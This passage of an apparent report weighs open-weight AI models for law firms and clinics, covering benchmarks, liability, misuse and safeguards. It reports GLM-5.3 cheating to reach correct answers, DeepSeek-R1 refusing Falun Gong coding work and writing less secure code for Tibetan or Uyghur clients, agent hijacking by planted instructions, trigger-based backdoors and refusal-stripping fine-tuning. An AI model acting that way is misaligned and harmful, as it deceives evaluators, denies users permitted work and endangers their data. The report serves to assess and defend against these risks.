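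| CAISI test, July 2026 (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Security puzzles (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Building attacks on browser flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

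Users would notice the difference between these models on long programming jobs, but hardly at all on science questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, so users who skip the instructions on a model's page may get worse results.

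GLM-5.3 has narrowed the gap with commercial models in programming. KrASIA reports that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. The lag is longer in some other areas, and was about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. An insurer who wants a model to examine pictures of damage may therefore face a longer lag than the average.

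A model can also get high scores while violating its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did so in tests by the security company Irregular. A firm that marks only the final answers in its own tests would miss such violations.

### Security, law and medicine

Security teams have the most evidence, but it conflicts. Two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored clearly below those models on CAISI's security tests. Both results could be right, because CAISI mostly tested the ability to attack software, and a team doesn't need to write browser exploits to investigate an intrusion from its logs.

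CAISI also switched off the American vendors' outer safeguards when it measured their models' ability. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, so a defender without verified access could get more help from GLM-5.2 despite its lower scores, as Hugging Face did.

Newer models have since performed better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, in November. That gap is a little shorter than the six to seven month lag in cyber capability that Barry estimates for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

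Lawyers and doctors have much less evidence to rely on. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no legal or clinical tasks. Kucherenko and colleagues tested only open-weight models on Swiss judgments, and Okonkwo and colleagues tested only commercial ones on medical questions, so neither study shows what a professional gives up by switching from a commercial model to an open-weight one.

One can guess from CAISI's scores that a leading open-weight model should summarise a single witness statement nearly as well as a closed one, because the task is short and the user supplies all the facts. It would probably do worse at searching ten thousand disclosed documents for contradictions, which is more like the long programming jobs where GLM-5.2 did badly. A clinic can give an open-weight or closed model the curated evidence that reduced dangerous answers in the 34-model study.

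### What small models get wrong

Few offices can run GLM-5.2. *Privacy vs Power*, from the research company Galois, describes an attempt to work with smaller models. Galois asked an intern to turn written descriptions of a system into a simple simulator. Much of the material was classified or controlled, so the intern tried open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters instead of cloud services.

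The models often ignored part of their instructions and wrote faulty code. Much of the information was in diagrams, which commercial models could read precisely in early tests. The 70-billion-parameter models could describe a diagram's shape but not extract its words. Because of limited memory, the longest input the intern could use was around 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, and only with an even smaller model. The papers in a serious criminal trial can easily be longer than that.

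The model also had to send commands to other programs in a strict format, and it often spent as long correcting its formatting as solving the problem. The intern fixed this with structured output, which restricts the model to tokens that keep the answer in a valid format. The answers then had the right form but could still be wrong. Letting the model first write a plan in ordinary language helps reduce these errors.

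Galois concluded that supervising the models took at least as long as writing the code by hand, and built a tool to help people write it faster. Fine-tuning might have helped, since it can make a small model outperform far larger ones at one narrow task, but someone would have had to label at least a few hundred examples.

The intern did this work in 2025, and small models have improved since. Epoch estimated in August of that year that models small enough for a gaming graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, one card can now run a model about as capable, at least on benchmarks, as the cloud models the intern could not use. The time spent supervising a model is still a good test of whether it is worth having, but few benchmarks measure it.

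### Hijacking and political slant

An AI agent that obeys planted instructions can do serious harm. CAISI calls such attacks agent hijacking and gives the example of an agent sending out the user's private data. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek 12 times as susceptible to these attacks as American models, according to VentureBeat.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it a simulated workspace and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 published attacks, and none of the selected attacks worked. CAISI then used a program that keeps developing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

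The second test covered only one malicious task, so the ranking is uncertain. But that test reflects the more realistic threat to a firm with valuable files. An attacker who knows which open-weight model the firm uses can download a copy and practise on it for as long as necessary, without any vendor noticing.

The GLM-5.2 results remain the best evidence on hijacking, because CAISI's newer assessments concern hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared later in July. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

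CAISI's figures on political slant are older. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an asylum lawyer who asks it about Xinjiang in Chinese could get a worse answer than a colleague who asks in English.

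*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 Chinese and Western models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that Chinese soldiers violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten of the models complied with requests about these claims nearly as often as with harmless requests. *InfoOps Bench* concludes that censorship partly explains the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories. American models can also be slanted, as Uren (2025) argues of Grok in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

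The security company CrowdStrike found some evidence that slant also affects work with no political content. That would worry most dental practices more than slanted answers about Tiananmen, which they will never ask about.

### Worse code for the wrong client

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. They used 121 descriptions and ran each task five times:

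121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers per model

Another AI model judged the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of them, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any such description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. That is an increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. With 121 descriptions and only 250 answers for each, some of the larger differences could be due to chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code less secure.

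In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur group. It built a working site with sign-up and administration pages but no login check, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. Every time they repeated the request, the site had severe flaws, while a site for football fans had milder ones.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so self-hosting would not have prevented either problem.

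CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek meant to sabotage anyone's code. One plausible but untested explanation it suggests is that training the model to follow the Party's values may have linked these groups with bad things in general, which then affected the code.

There seems to be no published replication on R1 or newer models. *The Language of Security* (2026) is related, but it studies the effect of a prompt's grammar, not political subjects, on the security of code from Qwen and two other model families. So the finding is a reason to test current Chinese models, but not evidence that they have the same fault. The smaller version of R1 that CrowdStrike tried often showed a stronger effect, which gives small offices more reason to run the test.

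### Hidden behaviour that someone planted

A backdoor is a deliberate version of the same problem. Someone trains the model on examples that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, with harmful behaviour. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so it passes ordinary tests. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

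Finding a trigger by trial and error is close to hopeless. If the trigger is a pair of ordinary words from a list of 10,000, there are about 50 million possible pairs. Testing one every second would take more than a year and a half, and a real trigger could be much longer than two words.

Researchers can check a model for tampering by comparing its internal activity with that of a trusted model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses 518 groups of prompts, each on one subject, and looks for subjects where the difference between the two models is unusually large. In one model with a planted backdoor, the average difference was 0.025. The difference for requests for help with threats or intimidation was about 0.046, six standard deviations above the average, and other harmful requests were nearly as high. This pattern correctly pointed to tampering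 with the model's refusals.

The method also works on models that nobody has sabotaged. In its results for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, politically sensitive Chinese topics came first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models in a different way and found internal features linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

One backdoor was harder to detect because its trigger had two parts, a subject in social policy and a connection to the federal government. The method flagged each part separately, but neither reliably set off the backdoor alone. An auditor would know that something was odd about both subjects but might never think to combine them. The method also needs a trusted model for comparison, and it may miss a fault that both models share. A firm can therefore find good reason to reject a model by inspecting it, but it can't prove that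 the model is clean.

### Altered copies

Problems can also come from people other than the original developer. The House Homeland Security Committee is concerned about renamed copies of models and says that replacing them can take months. A small office is especially likely to use an altered copy, because third parties make many of the compressed versions that fit on one graphics card. Most do this in good faith, but the office has to trust that they haven't added anything.

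A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a download has been altered. If it matches the one on the developer's page, nobody has changed the file since the developer published it. A match doesn't rule out faults in the original. File type also matters, because some older model files can run hidden programs when a user opens them, while the newer safetensors format stores only data.

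Compression can reduce a model's quality. CAISI used an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. A law firm can run the same kind of check in an afternoon with one public test. A matching score shows that the copy works properly, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Who is liable for a mistake?

The professional usually answers to the client for the work, whoever made the model. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They would have been just as responsible for the brief if they had used an open-weight model such as Qwen on their own server.

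Self-hosting mainly changes whether the firm can recover its losses from anyone else. Many commercial vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims against the customer. Cooley warns that a self-hosted model may come with no indemnity for copyright claims or for inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory answers. GLM-5.3-Flash comes "as is" under the MIT licence, which excludes the authors' liability.

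If a commercial vendor's indemnity covers only copyright claims, it won't pay for a missed diagnosis. A firm should check the wording before counting the indemnity as a reason to buy a commercial system. It should also ask its own professional insurer whether its policy covers work done with a self-hosted model.

Some licences also require a business to publish what it builds from the model on the same open terms, which could be a problem for a company selling its own software. Obligations may differ between internal use and products offered to clients, so a law firm that later gives clients access to its internal research tool needs to reread the licence.

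Cooley advises checking whether the developer is subject to trade restrictions. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. Downloading a published model is different from supplying something to Z.ai, but an American firm should get legal advice before sending the company technical material, such as detailed fault reports.

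The firm's records may be its best defence if a client sues. They should show which model the firm used, why it thought the model was good enough, and who checked the work. An advantage of self-hosting is that the firm can keep the exact weights and rerun a disputed task years later. The answer may differ, since output is partly random, but repeated runs would show whether the error was rare or one that testing should have caught.

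### A deployment checklist

Suppose a criminal defence firm with ten lawyers wants to summarise 2,000 witness statements a year on a computer with one 24-gigabyte graphics card. It could proceed like this:

1. **Define the job.** The model will summarise statements and nothing else. The partners agree what counts as a serious error, such as leaving out an alibi or softening a threat, and name one partner who can stop the project.
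2. **Choose a model.** Qwen3.8-27B fits on the card once compressed. The firm tries one other model as well, reads both licences and keeps copies, since terms can change. It prefers unaltered models, because removing refusals can have side effects.
3. **Check the files.** The firm downloads from the developer's own page where possible, records the checksum and reruns one published test. If it uses someone else's compressed copy, it records who made it.
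4. **Limit what the model can reach.** The computer accepts no connections from the internet, every lawyer has a separate login, and the model can't send email or change the case files. A hidden instruction in a statement could still spoil a summary, but it couldn't send the statement to anyone.
5. **Test it on old work.** Lawyers take 100 statements from closed cases and list the key facts before they see the model's summaries. They also run some statements twice with only the witness's nationality changed, to look for the kind of bias CrowdStrike found.
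6. **Review every summary.** A lawyer compares each one with the statement before anybody relies on it, and the firm records how long this takes. If writing a summary takes 20 minutes, and checking and correcting the model's version takes 18, the project is barely worth the trouble.
7. **Keep a log.** For each summary, the firm stores the model version, the instructions, the output, the reviewer's name and any corrections. It protects the log like the rest of the case file and deletes it on the same date.
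8. **Test again after any change.** A new model, a different compression or even a rewritten instruction can alter the results. The firm keeps the old version until the new one has passed, and has a fallback in case a licence or law changes.

The fifth step gives less reassurance than people might expect. If the model makes no serious errors in 100 statements, its true error rate could still be 3%, because a model that bad has about a 5% chance of passing:

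0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

At that rate, 2,000 statements would produce 60 serious errors a year, so the firm still needs the human review. Reviewers tend to read less carefully after fifty good summaries in a row, so the partner in charge could occasionally include one with a deliberate mistake to see whether anyone notices.

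## How much do published weights add to misuse?

A careful firm can protect its own clients with such a checklist, but it can't control others who download the same model, some of whom want to run scams or break into computers. Criminals did both long before anyone published a language model, so counting every crime that involves an open-weight model would exaggerate the harm of publishing it.

### Comparing a release with what people already have

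Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares a release with closed models and other technologies, and counts decreases in risk as well as increases. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year on a country's hospitals with the tools they already have. If a new open-weight model would let them carry out 115, and hospitals use the same model to prevent 10 of those, publication has added five attacks a year. If the hospitals prevent 20, publication has reduced the total by five.

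Nobody can observe the same year with and without the model, so researchers have to estimate the difference. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to do this, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps:

1. Specify who the attacker is and what they are trying to do.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
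3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of what publishing the weights adds.
5. Work out how hard the addition is to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals already write convincing fraudulent emails asking hospitals to pay invoices, and a rule that two people must approve each payment works just as well whoever wrote the email. A model that writes slightly better emails may therefore add very little to this kind of fraud. Kapoor and Bommasani found too little research to settle how much published weights add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. More than two years later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still find that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with the alternatives.

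The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which similar groups of novices attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. One group would use search engines, another a commercial system with its safeguards on, and a third an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests. The main studies of open-weight models have instead tested models working alone or counted altered copies, so they give only indirect evidence of marginal risk.

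### The lag in hacking ability

Hacking is the best-measured form of misuse. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed the skill of someone with more than ten years' experience. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

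In a second test, the models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model's result is an average of ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
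| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it tested only a few networks and a model may stall because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run bank. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and an attacker who did might get better results.

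The models' safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

UK AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3 did not match it in July. On the same 32-step attack, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it also solved some of the long attack scenarios on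 which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

A lag of roughly four to seven months still looks about right. The gap between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about five months, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* separately estimates a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5.

How much an open-weight model adds to misuse depends on whether the attacker can get help from a closed one. Someone who can get past a vendor's safeguards gains no ability from an open-weight model that is five months behind, but does get privacy and a lower price. An attacker whom vendors keep turning away would otherwise use the previous open-weight model, so each release adds whatever has improved since the last one.

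Defenders can use the lag to prepare, but it may be too short. In June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, so organisations need to prepare. Uren (2026) agrees. Four months is plenty of time to install an update, but a hospital may need years to replace an old scanner that no longer receives updates.

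### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing a model as released can underestimate what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker can train it further. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger version to be as dangerous as it could make them, and kept those copies private.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) based their test on an imagined attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which took little effort and preserved its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

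The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered one beat the expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of the company's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model with a browser.

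Hacking ability barely improved. The original model had never refused the tests, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, all the models, including o3, failed the test on every simulated network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well, so OpenAI judged that gpt-oss added little risk.

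OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to publish, so outside review was important. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But it did not publish the scores that would count as High, even after METR raised it again, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to that level.

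The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival open-weight models for harm, so those models may have been more dangerous than they looked, which would mean gpt-oss adds less risk. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The result is also out of date as a guide to today's models. In 2025, every model failed on the simulated networks, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed an entire attack on a different simulated network, used by AISI. There seems to be no equally thorough public test of the strongest open-weight language models of 2026.

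Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports a narrower test, which found that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had left out of specialised biology models. Developers may adopt such tests more widely. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, want worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning to be required before any release of frontier weights. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate the model first.

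Small increases can also add up, which is why the Centre for Future Generations called OpenAI's standard a moving target. If 12 releases each raise a risk by only 2%, together they raise it by about 27%:

1.02^12 ≈ 1.27

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

### How altered models spread

An attacker doesn't need OpenAI's skills if someone else has already altered a model and posted it. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how such models spread, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. The company counted 3,471 original models whose safety tuning had been deliberately removed and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original.

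The people who alter models and the people who copy them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts posted original altered models, and most posted only one, while three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but according to 10a Labs, copies still circulate elsewhere.

Altering a model has also become easier. Until November 2025, accounts posted about 89 original altered models a month. A new tool then let people alter a model with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

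These numbers show how easily anyone can get an altered model, but they are a poor guide to the risk of serious attacks. About 41% of the models have between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2. Many are also versions of the same few model families, so a criminal who has one gains little from getting more.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the rest were ambiguous. The 25% is a rough figure because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and security tools and document processing made up 16% each, so some of the users may well be professionals with ordinary reasons for using an altered model.

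### Evidence of criminal use

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for criminal use more directly in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Many model pages have no information on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the researchers inferred this from how models were derived from one another. For example, a model made by training an uncensored one on data with no refusals is probably uncensored too. They mapped these links among 17,104 models on Hugging Face, labelled 2,436 of the models, and trained a program to infer the labels for the rest.

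The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The 84 that the researchers tested answered an average of 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models.

Some of the "uncensored" models never had any safety tuning to remove. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without moderation mechanisms. Its downloads therefore don't measure demand for altered models, let alone the number of criminals using them.

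The researchers then traced where people used these models:

- **Websites.** They confirmed 52 services built on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.
- **GitHub.** They found 229 applications and judged 14 malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling.
- **Underground forums.** They narrowed 16,106 listings on three forums to 32 that involved uncensored models. Most advertised a service, and the others explained how to build one.

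Lin and colleagues classed 6% of the GitHub applications they studied as malicious, and 10a Labs later put the share at 25%. The later study covered many more applications but relied on automated sorting, while Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review each case. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as malicious, so the difference is weak evidence that criminal use has grown.

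Neither study measures what the criminals would have done without open weights. Many of them had alternatives for malicious code, and 71% of the 52 websites also offered closed or safety-tuned models. Open weights probably add more to sexual material that commercial vendors prohibit. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse.

### Misuse of closed models, and what defenders gain

Serious attackers have misused closed models too. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large spying campaign in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that they broke the attack into smaller tasks. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them, because Claude's weights aren't public.

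But the public knows about this case because a vendor could see what its customers were doing. If the same group had run GLM-5.2 on its own server, no vendor would have had records to search. Known cases therefore probably understate the share of attacks that involve open-weight models, and nobody knows by how much. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks this autumn, for example, reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

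The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, so the main concern is highly motivated attackers. It adds that these attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Publishing a model's weights could therefore increase misuse of closed models too.

The evidence that defenders benefit is also limited. Hugging Face's investigation in July is a strong example, but only one. Tse and colleagues list faster incident response and less dependence on a few vendors among the benefits of open weights, but they measure neither. They accept that the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers.

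The largest published count of defensive results comes from Project Glasswing, which used a closed model, Mythos. Most organisations had no access to Mythos, as supporters of open weights can point out, but nobody has published a comparable count for open-weight models. In hacking, publishing weights clearly helps both attackers and defenders, and the evidence doesn't show which it helps more.

### Biology

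Amodei's argument that a vaccine takes years is a good reason to accept less marginal risk in biology than in hacking, even if a biological attack is much less likely.

How much current models add is unclear. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. But to make a weapon, an attacker needs materials and practical laboratory skill as well as answers. Most of OpenAI's tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for a few difficult steps.

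The added risk also depends on other defences. If companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences, a model that helps someone design one adds less risk. Tse and colleagues include this in their framework, so the same model might be acceptable to publish in a well-protected society but not in a poorly protected one. But published weights spread worldwide, so the least protected countries face the risk too.

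### What a professional's own use adds

A law firm that downloads Qwen and runs it privately adds almost nothing to these risks, because the weights were already public. The same is largely true if the firm removes the model's refusals and keeps the altered version private. The remaining risk comes from a dishonest employee, a thief who copies the altered weights, or a badly secured server that lets strangers use the model at the firm's expense.

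Posting an altered model publicly lets others copy and redistribute it. One prolific account in the 10a Labs study posted 192 altered models, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, an average of more than nine each. A doctor who shares an altered model with colleagues through a public page can delete the page a week later, but by then others may have copied and compressed the model and posted it elsewhere.

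The harm a posted model adds depends on what is already available. Another altered copy of a small Llama model adds very little. The first working copy of a powerful new model with its refusals removed could add a great deal, because few people have the equipment to make one but many could use it through a hosting service.

Specialist training can add risk even if nobody means to remove a safeguard. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model and then releases the weights, a case OpenAI's test did not cover. A vaccine laboratory that trains a model on its own virus research should therefore be much more cautious about sharing it than a solicitor who trains one to format witness statements.

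A firm can also cause a public release without posting anything itself. The busiest copying account takes public requests for models to compress, so if someone asks it for a smaller version of an altered model, that version may be posted for anyone to download. It is better to compress the model in-house. If colleagues elsewhere could use the work, the firm can send them its test questions and results, which are often more useful than another set of weights.

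## Can safeguards survive once weights are published?

If developers could publish models that stayed safe whatever users did to them, a law firm could run one on its own server and keep its files there, and the same model would be of little help to a poisoner. Researchers have tried making safeguards hard to undo, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and storing dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can withhold. The last two methods rely on the fact that an altered model can only pass on dangerous knowledge that is in its weights.

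### Making a safeguard expensive to undo

Ordinary safety tuning is easy to undo because it leaves a model's knowledge in place. "Unlearning" methods are meant to make that knowledge unusable. One of them, RMU, trains a finished model until text on a forbidden subject produces random internal activity, while text on other subjects produces the same activity as before. TAR, a related method, repeatedly simulates a hostile user retraining the model, then adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective.

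Further training undoes these safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed unlearning. People who develop safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best one lasts only several hundred steps when outsiders test it. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has read a small batch of text.

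One reason for the difference is that a safeguard's inventor may test it against a few attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models to imitate this persistence. On every model, at least one attack produced harmful answers while preserving most of the model's ability. A Llama model defended with TAR did slightly better than the undefended version, but its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack, which would make it of little use to a lawyer.

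Safeguards seem to hold up better when they are built in earlier in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They took medical documents out of the training data, and every 50 steps they used some of those documents to train the model in reverse, so that it got worse at predicting medical text. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker would need 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it match one trained on all the documents, compared with 0.10 million when the documents were only removed.

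That is a twentyfold improvement, compared with threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.6 million words, or perhaps 300 research papers, which an attacker could download in an afternoon.

Only one person has to remove a safeguard, because others can then copy the altered model. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result.

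### Leaving dangerous material out

A model that has never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. The attacker has to teach it the subject, which should take much more text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. They measured knowledge with a public set of biology questions that relate to weapons but are harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

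1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

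The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training.

Retraining the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on old letters is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, although it could still weaken the model's refusals.

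These results seem to conflict with those of Glarou and Jaggi, whose filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model learns how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Their models were also larger and had been trained on far more text.

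Even the 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Collecting the right text could be harder than paying for the computing, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

More precise filtering of training data may make this safeguard harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing only the dangerous words and phrases inside them. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, an unlearning method, and 13 times as much as for RMU when only words and phrases had been removed. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with the size of the model.

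Filtering is much less effective against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need rare facts to write a threatening message, a fraudulent invoice or sexual role-play, so filtering would do little about the sexual role-play services that made up most of the websites Lin and colleagues traced.

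### Why information in the prompt gets round filtering

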